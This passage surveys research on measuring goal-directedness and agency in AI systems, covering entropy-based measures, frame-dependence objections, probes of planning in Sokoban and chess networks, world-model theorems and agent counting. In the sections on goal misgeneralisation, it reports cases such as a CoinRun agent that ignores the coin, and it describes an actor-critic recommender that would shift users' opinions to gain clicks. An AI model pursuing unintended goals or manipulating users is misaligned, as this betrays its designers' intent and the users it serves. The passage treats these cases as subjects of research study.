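The counterfactual test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires changing the system's environment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure that does not require such changes. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing that every action is equally likely.

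The assumption that a system pursues a utility function does not yet say how well it does so. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. Randomness here means entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Taking the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of performance. These policies serve as models of how the system might act, and the score uses whichever model predicts best:

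MEG(π, U) = maxₘ E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function and m is one of the models. The sum covers all the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action taken, s is what the system observes beforehand and n is the number of actions available. The expectation averages over what happens when the system follows π. The score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

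For a single decision, the models have the form

m(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where the sum covers every available action d′. The parameter β stands for competence. At 0 the model is a uniform guess, and as β grows the model puts more probability on the best action.

In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 otherwise. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has β = ln 2 and gives that move a probability of 0.8. Compared with a uniform guess, the model gains log₂ 0.8 + 1 = 0.68 bits when the mouse moves towards the cheese and loses 1.32 bits when it moves away. The mouse's score is the average, 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that flips a coin scores 0. MacDermott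 and colleagues report 0.19 and 0.69 for the first two mice because they use natural logarithms.

The mouse on the ice, which cannot see the cheese, gets the same scores. Going right is worth 0.70 to it and going left 0.30, and for any probability of going right there is a value of β that matches it. Always going right therefore scores 1 bit, going right 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and flipping a coin scores 0.

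The clockwork mouse that always goes right also scores 1 bit, because the measure doesn't depend on why a mouse goes right. It still scores 1 bit after the cheese has moved to the left, because the models include policies with negative β, which do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it. They suggest a signed version, in which policies that do worse than random choice score below zero. The clockwork mouse's signed score falls from 1 to −1 when the cheese moves, while a mouse that adapts scores 1 both times. The signed measure would therefore distinguish the two mice if applied before and after an intervention, but MacDermott and colleagues leave the use of the measure on interventions to future work.

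Doubling every utility or adding a constant does not change the score. The score is always 0 for a utility function that the system cannot affect. Its upper limit is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision, so ten choices between two actions can yield at most 10 bits. A longer task can provide more evidence of a goal, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

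If the researcher does not know which utility function to test, the score is the highest one for any function in a chosen class. The choice of class matters because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some function of its own actions, for the same reason that some utility function fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using functions of the resulting states. Unlike terminal arrows, the measure still cannot separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a target only through an intermediate variable, its score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the target. The mouse on the ice therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese.

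### Experiments with the measure

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The agent receives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, researchers took policies that act optimally except for a fixed proportion of random moves. They measured how well the environment's own reward predicted each policy, then searched for the utility function that predicted that policy best, using a small neural network to represent the candidate functions.

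| Proportion of random moves | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The score for the environment's reward is already low when one move in ten is random. This is probably because the models make mistakes less often when they would lose more reward, whereas a random move by these policies is as likely to be towards the cliff as in any other direction.

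The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by increasing the number of goal squares from one to four. The environment's reward scored 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that success on an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation, although the score rises slightly at the last step. They also searched for the utility function with the highest score, and the best one found scored between 32.1 and 35.4 for every number of goal squares. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares still predicted its behaviour well. With one goal square, the search found a function that scored only 34.3, less than the environment's reward. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' warning that the search may miss the best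 function and gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

These experiments show that the measure responds to competence and task difficulty. They do not test whether it can distinguish a planner from a stored table, which it could not do if both took the same actions in the same situations.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) test a policy without having to guess its goal. They compare how likely the policy is to arise from solving for a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to arise from choosing a policy at random. To estimate this ratio, they trained classifiers on policies from 10,000 small random environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less often. This too is evidence about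 the kind of behaviour that optimisation tends to produce, and a classifier could wrongly rate a policy as goal-directed because it moves around a lot.

### The objection that goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that no measure of this kind is objective, because a high score shows a good fit between a system and the model a researcher has chosen for it. The paper supports this with variations on the mouse example in which nothing the agent does affects the outcome. The grid may contain no cheese, a stone may replace the mouse, or a black hole may replace the cheese and swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. In all these cases, random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour.

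The formula handles these cases better than the verbal definition. When every policy has the same expected utility, the only model is the uniform guess, and the score is 0, which means that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal. The paper argues that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed, but a behaviour that scores 0 provides no evidence of a goal even if every other behaviour also scores 0. The example without cheese does show that the measure can miss a goal, since a mouse that searches an empty grid may well want cheese. The counterfactual test is more useful here, because an experimenter can add cheese and see whether the mouse goes to it.

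It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to keep it for later. All of these descriptions fit the same run. An experimenter can rule some of them out, for example by feeding the mouse first or by replacing the cheese with other food. No finite set of experiments rules out every alternative, so the goal always remains somewhat uncertain, but some descriptions are still better than others. If a well-fed mouse ignores the cheese, the claim that it wants cheese whether or not it is hungry is false, whichever model the observer prefers.

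The paper also argues that the measure breaks down when agents influence one another. If two mice look for the same cheese and each takes the other's behaviour into account, a causal graph in which each decision depends on the other contains a loop, and the usual probability formulas no longer apply. Methods from game theory can handle the loop, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Part of this problem comes from how the paper draws the graph. Mice that move at the same moment cannot respond to each other's current move. Instead, each mouse's decision rule depends on the other mouse, and the graphs of Kenton and colleagues allow loops between mechanisms such as these rules. The amount of computation is still an obstacle. A researcher can avoid it by holding one mouse's policy fixed and measuring the other, but the score then applies only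 to that partner. In the two-robot game, for example, a robot A that always goes Left scores 1 bit for the team reward beside a partner that always goes Left, and 0 beside a partner that goes Right with probability 0.375.

According to the paper, looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty. The authors trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The authors conclude that networks can realise the same goal in many ways, so goals leave no common trace in the weights. They concede that the choice of classifier may explain the failure. The result also has limited bearing on Xu and Rivera's method, which uses features of a policy's behaviour or a network's internal activity rather than raw weights.

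The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. MacDermott and colleagues say their score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goals. The critics accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure goals directly.

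### The objection that agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. It takes an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that judging whether a system has any of these features requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. It calls the set of such choices a reference frame.

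The result of a behavioural test can depend on how the tester describes the system. Robot A's rule for 20 rounds passes the counterfactual test under one description and fails it under another. Similarly, a policy that maps each input to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but fixed if only a change in the mapping counts. The boundary around a person using a stick may include the stick or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, so testers need a further principle to decide whether the goal is meaningful.

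Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on their frame, the choice of variables. In their example, a model includes the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. The blueprint is then the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness. MacDermott and colleagues add that the same mouse counts as an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in an equivalent model without them. They say that the procedure never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Their own measure avoids that problem, but it still depends on the choice of variables.

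It is therefore hard to deny that a verdict on agency depends on some choices. It is less clear that those choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues claim. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two observers who agree on a frame can measure it and get the same result. The comparison is imperfect, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames and Abel and colleagues offer none for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They do suggest comparing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour.

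The right frame often depends on the purpose of the question. An engineer who wants to know what robot A will do in a new building should test the deployed robot without its training process and count a change in its movements as adaptation. Someone who wants to know why the robot always goes Left should include the training process. The robot fails the test in the engineer's frame, but the robot and its training process together pass in the other. These results are compatible because they concern different systems.

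### Which of the four conditions the tests detect

The three versions of robot A (lookup table, planner and unexamined network) all go Left beside a partner that always goes Left, so each scores 1 bit for the team reward. If an experimenter announces new payoffs that favour Right, the planner switches to Right at once and the small lookup table does not. If the network also switches, the experimenter learns that it responds to the announced payoffs, but not whether it plans.

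| Condition | Counterfactual test | Maximum-entropy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts outcomes | Indirect evidence, if the system responds correctly before trying the changed action | Not detected |
| Ranks outcomes | Detects which outcomes affect the choice, if the experimenter varies the right ones | Shows how well a proposed utility function fits |
| Searches for options | Not detected | Not detected |
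| Acts on what it finds | Shows that actions depend on their effects, but not that a search produced them | Shows that actions fit a utility function they can affect |

The counterfactual test is most informative about the ranking of outcomes. It can show that a robot responds to the payoffs and ignores the lamp, and terminal arrows can show which of several outcomes the robot values for its own sake. The measure can compare proposed utility functions, but its unsigned version does not distinguish a robot that seeks an outcome from one that avoids it. Neither method proves that the robot contains a ranking. A robot following a fixed rule to go Right whenever its partner is likely enough to do so responds correctly to changes in the partner, and only a change in the payoffs reveals that the rule does not take them into account.

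Whether a switch in behaviour is evidence of prediction depends on how the system learns of the change. If robot A switches only after several losses, trial and error is enough to explain it. If it switches as soon as it is told about payoffs it has never experienced, trial and error during deployment cannot explain the switch, but the robot may have either forecast the result or used a stored response. A forecast becomes more plausible as the robot handles more varied and unfamiliar changes, because a table of stored responses would have to be larger to cover them.

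Failing the test does not show that a system makes no predictions. The robot that chooses alphabetically has a perfect simulator but never adapts. A planner can also fail because its poor model of the world makes it miss the change. Search is harder still to detect from behaviour, because a planner and a stored copy of its choices act identically in every case the copy covers. Telling them apart in those cases requires internal evidence of what the system computes before it acts.

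## What trained policies are found to predict

Researchers have looked for internal evidence of planning mostly in networks that play puzzle games and board games, where they can compare what a network seems to forecast with what happens next. Some of the most detailed results come from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that tries to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and another 10 when all four are in place. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 at every step.

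The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every grid square, and the network updates all three layers three times before each move. The agent's designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. After 250 million steps of model-free training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

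Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the evaluated sequences influence how it acts. This definition is close to Arbital's conditions for choosing by consequences, though it leaves the ranking of outcomes implicit.

To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible labels were up, down, left, right and never, and the correct label depended on what the agent did later in the episode. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself.

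The scores below are F1 scores for the second of the three layers, averaged over the five possible answers. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| What the probe predicts | Squares the probe can use | Score from the board | Score from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps | One | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| The agent's steps | 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.89 |
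| Box pushes | One | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Box pushes | 3-by-3 patch | 0.52 | 0.95 |

A probe given a single square of the board can predict little about the future. A probe given the network's memory for that square can predict much more, so the network must have combined information from elsewhere on the board. Adding neighbouring squares helps the board probe a lot but the network probe only slightly, which suggests that the network stores its forecast for a square at the matching place in its memory. Probes for a list of the network's next ten moves did only a little better than the comparison probes, so the plan seems to be a map of routes rather than a sequence of moves.

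A forecast that a probe can read might still have no effect on what the agent does. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers then altered its memory by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with random patterns as a control.

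| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the smaller gaps call for some caution. The gaps in the third layer are large for both kinds of route, and the stored routes clearly influence what the agent does.

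The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less direct. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it first plans to push a box through a corridor, then replaces that plan, which would have failed, with a longer route that works. They also built levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The agent tends to make this mistake unless the researchers first force it to stand still for a few steps, which gives the network more time to update its memory. It needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A search that works back from the far end would take longer in a longer corridor, whereas retrieving a stored response should not.

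The agent can also revise a plan during an episode, although its parameters are frozen. In the examples where researchers added a wall across its planned route, it found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched only some of the time. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. If so, it would fail a counterfactual test that offers a better route, even though it passes one that blocks its planned route.

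Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found 59 channels that record planned movements, each holding one number per square. A high value in a "down" channel means a box on that square will go down. Fixed weights between the channels extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned model of the game. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps. Where routes conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

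Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. They found similar channels and weights in four more networks they trained separately. They could not interpret 21 of the channels, so the account is incomplete, but it includes prediction, a search over routes and a crude ranking that favours open routes over blocked ones.

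Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well. Its rules are local, its boxes and targets are obvious places to start a search, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in some other architectures and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

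### Forecasts that do not decide the move

Earlier evidence of look-ahead came from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In puzzles that the network solved, it represented the player's next move after the opponent's reply, and this information affected its choice of first move. The study followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence.

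Leela is a less clear case of planning arising without a planner than the Sokoban agent is. The full engine searches through lines of play, and training pushes the network's proposals towards the moves the search examined most. The network has therefore learned from a planner's output, as an imitator learns from someone who reasons about consequences.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) that the same network often computes the right move and then plays another. They read off the move the network would make at each of its 15 layers, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

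The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. When they altered the network's activity to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In these positions, the network forecasts the winning line and can rank the results correctly, but a learned preference for a kind of move overrides the forecast. Because the network does not act on its forecast there, it falls short of Arbital's fourth condition, though it may meet it elsewhere.

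### When competence requires a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. This model is an estimate of the probability P that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The goals are built from simple ones, such as reaching a given state next or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, or be free to achieve either of two sequences of them. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

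The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and an agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the full state of the environment.
- Its policy is deterministic and takes the goal as an input.
- For every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have.

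Anyone who can query such a policy with different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error no larger than this:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

On the icy floor from the mouse example, a move succeeds with probability 0.75. For an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.20 at depth 11, 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.020 at depth 1,001. The model must therefore become more accurate as the agent masters longer goals.

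The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can try a slippery move 11 times, and must commit beforehand to succeeding either at least 8 times or at most 7 times. An optimal robot chooses "at least 8" only if the move succeeds with a probability above about 0.68. If it also chooses "at most 8" over "at least 9", the probability must be between about 0.68 and 0.76.

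Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks. It derives guarantees for one transition at a time, from an agent's competence at goals that isolate that transition. An agent might therefore need an accurate model of only some parts of its environment.

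Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves a model can be recovered from the policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A researcher could recover a model even from a lookup table that an engineer had filled in beforehand, if the table had an entry for every goal and history.

The theorem does not cover a policy trained for a single team task. Such a policy usually takes no goal as an input, so a researcher cannot offer it the choices the proof relies on. If the task is a Dec-POMDP, the policy also sees only part of the environment. While its partners are still learning, the transition probabilities it faces keep changing, because the results of its actions depend on their policies. The two-robot game also lasts only one step. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an optimal agent whose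 goals all concern the immediate result of its first action.

None of this rules out a model. The Sokoban agent learned part of a model even though it trained on one kind of task, perhaps because every level arranged the walls and boxes differently. A team that always meets the same situation has less need for a model, since a fixed response can earn the same reward.

Freezing the partners removes one of these obstacles. If robot B has a fixed policy and no memory, its behaviour is a regular part of robot A's environment, like the walls. A version of robot A that could reach many goals alongside B might then have to learn how B behaves. It could do so without representing B as making choices, and without learning anything about how a different partner would behave.

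### Partners from other training runs

In self-play, agents train with copies of themselves or with partners that learn alongside them. Cross-play tests them by pairing agents from separate training runs. Suppose an engineer trains the two robots many times, and half of the pairs end up always going Left and the other half always going Right. In self-play the pairs earn 6 or 10, an average of 8. If the engineer pairs robots at random across runs, a quarter of the new pairs both go Left, a quarter both go Right, and half go different ways and earn nothing. The new pairs earn 4 on average, the same as two untrained robots choosing at random.

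This fall in score became well known around 2020 through research on two cooperative games. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. In Overcooked, players share a kitchen and have to divide the work of preparing dishes. In both games, agents trained by self-play could score well with their usual partners and much worse with unfamiliar ones. For example, two groups of Hanabi agents might each have a convention that works within the group, but one uses a hint about colour to mean "play this card" and the other uses it to mean "keep this card".

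Du and colleagues describe cooperation with unfamiliar partners, often called "ad hoc teamwork", as a general problem for multi-agent learning. They say a core difficulty is exposing agents to sufficiently diverse behaviour during training. One method prepares a policy for each of several types of teammate. The agent watches what a new partner does, assigns it to a type and switches to the matching policy. This can improve scores without enabling the agent to forecast, because the agent may have learned only which response goes with which pattern of past actions. Success with unfamiliar partners, like failure, therefore doesn't settle how an agent chooses.

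### Habit or mistaken belief?

An agent may do worse in cross-play for at least two reasons. It may follow a convention without forecasting anything, or it may forecast the result of its action from a false belief about its partner. In the second case, robot A goes Left because it expects its new partner to go Left, as its training partner always did, but the new partner goes Right.

An experimenter can tell these apart if the robot takes the payoffs as an input. Let x be the payoff when both robots go Left, and let p be the probability that robot A assigns to its partner going Right. A robot that forecasts and wants the team reward goes Right when

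10p > x(1 − p), that is, when x < 10p / (1 − p).

The experimenter lowers x from 6 and notes where the robot switches. If it switches at 2.5, its belief p is 0.2. Raising the payoff for Right from 10 to 20 should then move the switch to 5. A robot with a fixed habit never switches, and one with a rule fitted to the old payoffs will probably switch at the wrong point. If the experimenter next shows the robot that its partner goes Right, a robot that can update its belief should switch even with x at 6.

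A frozen policy may be unable to take in new payoffs or correct a belief about its partner. If such a robot keeps going Left, its behaviour fits both explanations, so the experimenter has to examine its internal state. The experimenter could adapt Bush and colleagues' method, using a probe to try to read the partner's next action from the robot's memory, then changing the stored forecast to see whether the robot's own action changes.

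- If the probe finds no forecast of the partner, that favours habit, though the robot may hold a forecast in a form that the probe cannot read.
- If the robot expects Left, and changing that forecast to Right makes it go Right, then it has a false belief and acts on it.
- If the robot correctly expects Right but goes Left anyway, a false belief does not explain the failure. Something else overrides the forecast, as the preference for safe moves does in the chess network.

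The original pair of robots would be poor subjects for this experiment because they always went Left together. Robot A's forecast, if it had one, never varied, so an experimenter using a probe could mistake A's own intention for a belief about B. The experimenter should train robot A with several partners whose actions it can anticipate from their earlier behaviour, and include trials in which the two robots turn different ways. In a longer game, performance may also fall simply because an unfamiliar partner leads the team into situations that neither agent met in training, where habits and forecasts can both fail. Putting the agent into the same situations with its usual partner would show how much of the fall comes from the situations alone.

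Richens and colleagues suggest another way to find out what an agent predicts, for agents that accept many goals. Their procedure recovers an agent's model, including its mistakes, on the assumption that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. In principle, a researcher could apply it to a robot with a fixed partner to find out what the robot expects the partner to do. But the result would depend on the assumption, which an agent that acts from habit does not satisfy.

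### Competence in pursuit of something else

Even an agent with accurate forecasts may pursue something other than its trained objective. For example, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform video game, by rewarding it for reaching a coin at the far end of every level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an outcome its designers did not intend.

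The agent's design objective was to get the coin. During training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The agent's behaviour on the new levels fits an agent whose goal is to reach the end, but it also fits one that has only learned to move right and avoid obstacles, without forecasting where this will take it. The experiment shows that what the agent does competently differs from the objective it trained on, but it does not settle whether the agent is consequentialist.

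The Sokoban agent raises the same issue with better evidence of planning. Its plans connect boxes to targets, which is also how it earned most of its reward in training. Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with the agent missing from the board, so it could not move anything or earn reward. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some cases it later lost them. Bush and colleagues suggest that it searches for workable routes between boxes and targets. If so, the agent ranks plans by where the boxes end up, and changing the reward without changing how the board looks would not change its plans.

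In a team, goal misgeneralisation can lower cross-play scores just as a habit or a false belief can. Suppose that robot A's goal is to reach the lamp at the end of the left-hand passage. With a partner that goes Right, A earns 0 even if it predicts the partner's choice perfectly, because it doesn't use the team reward to rank the passages. Telling A about the new partner or the payoffs would not make it switch, so an experimenter might mistakenly attribute its failure to habit. Moving the lamp to the right-hand passage would reveal the mistake, because A would follow it.

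## Whether agents with one objective count as one agent

Two robots that share a reward and always act together are not obviously two agents. A person's hands also act together, and nobody treats them as separate agents with a common goal. The number of agents matters for prediction, because a single agent that controlled both robots and wanted the team reward would send both Right and earn 10. The trained pair goes Left and earns 6, although each robot plays a best response to the other.

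### A human and a robot with the same utility

Kenton and colleagues report that their procedure for discovering agents miscounts the agents in an assistance game, a model of a robot helping a human. The two share one utility function, but only the human knows the human's preference, and the robot sees only what the human does. Each acts twice, and all four actions affect the utility. The procedure identifies a single agent that makes all four decisions.

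The mistake comes from how the procedure groups decisions. It identifies terminal arrows, which show that a decision rule responds to something the agent values for its own sake, then gives the same label to all decisions and utilities connected by a chain of these arrows. In the assistance game, terminal arrows run from the single utility to all four decision rules, so all four decisions get the same label.

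This way of grouping works well when each agent has its own utility. In another example, a robot chooses an action at each of two times, and a human can override its choice. Both of the robot's decisions respond to the same utility, so the procedure correctly assigns them to one agent. But the grouping ignores what each decision-maker knows, so it treats a robot that acts twice the same as a human and a robot who share a utility and act once each.

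The proof that the procedure works relies on an assumption that rules out shared utilities. The assumption concerns a diagram in which a line joins each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects, leaving out effects that pass through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of the diagram must contain the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each. The assistance game violates this assumption because its diagram has one connected piece but two agents. Kenton and colleagues believe that their graph of which decision rules respond to what is still correct in this case, and that only the labels are wrong.

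They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might distinguish agents that share a utility. An agent has sufficient recall if its own decision rules never depend on one another in a loop. Suppose one robot passes two forks and remembers everything it has seen and done. Its best turn at the first fork depends on what it will do at the second, but its best turn at the second, given where it is, does not depend on the rule it used at the first, so there is no loop.

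A human and a robot can easily form a loop, in which each one's best rule depends on the other's. Suppose the human is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and can point at the teapot or the coffee pot before the robot brings a drink. The pair earns 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. The human should point at the drink they want if the robot brings whatever they point at, and at the other drink if the robot always brings the opposite. Both conventions earn 1 every time, and a mismatch between them earns 0. The loop is evidence that the two rules do not belong to one agent with sufficient recall, so a modified procedure could give them different labels.

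Kenton and colleagues leave this repair to future work, and it would not always give the expected number of agents. A forgetful robot that earns a reward for turning the same way at two forks has a loop between its own two rules, so the procedure would count it as two agents. The procedure would also still count some pairs of robots as one agent. If robot B sees robot A's move before choosing, B's best rule is to copy A, whatever rule A uses, so there is no loop. Counting them as one agent does little harm here. A goes Right because B will follow, and the pair earns 10, as a single agent would.

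### An actor and a critic with different utilities

A system can also have parts with different utilities that behave as one agent. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward for each available action and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single step. The action *a* affects the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward *r*. The critic's prediction for the action is Q(a), and the two utilities are

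actor: Q(a)

critic: −(r − Q(a))²

The actor maximises the critic's prediction of the reward, and the critic gets the same utility for correctly predicting a reward of 0 as for correctly predicting a reward of 1, so neither maximises the reward itself.

Suppose there are two states, and the reward is 1 with probability 0.1 in state 0 and with probability 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts

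Q(0) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Q(1) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

and the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the predictions swap too, and the actor takes action 0. The system as a whole takes the action with the higher expected reward in both cases.

The actor and the critic respond differently when the experimenter tests them separately. If the effects of the actions change while the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor behaves as before, because its utility depends only on the predictions. The critic does respond to the change. The procedure therefore finds two agents with separate utilities, which is correct at this level of detail.

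A researcher who models only one part of the system as an agent can misjudge the system's incentives. In a standard incentive analysis, an agent has no incentive to control a variable as a means to its utility unless that variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. The critic's prediction affects its own utility directly, without passing through the state or the reward. A model in which only the critic is an agent would therefore imply that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues reject this conclusion because the system clearly does try to influence both.

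Suppose an actor-critic system recommends articles, where the state is the user's opinions and the reward is clicks. The critic only predicts clicks, and the actor only follows the predictions. Together they will choose articles that change the user's opinions whenever doing so brings more clicks, which an analysis of the critic alone would miss.

The incentive does appear in a coarser model, in which one agent chooses the action and has the reward as its utility. Kenton and colleagues offer this model as another accurate description of the same system but do not explain what makes it accurate.

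### Groups that a one-agent model predicts

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a group as a collective agent if a model with one rational agent in place of the group correctly predicts what the group does, including after an experimenter changes something. People already reason this way when they say that a country wants something or that a company has a new strategy. The group does not need a leader or a common objective. A jazz band improvising together might qualify, and so might a market of buyers and sellers.

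To make this precise, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler model of the group. Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns the values of the detailed variables V into values of the simpler variables V*. For example, it turns "A goes Left" and "B goes Left" into "the pair chooses Left–Left". The other, ω, turns an intervention y on the members' circumstances or decision rules into an intervention on the simpler model. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if

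P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

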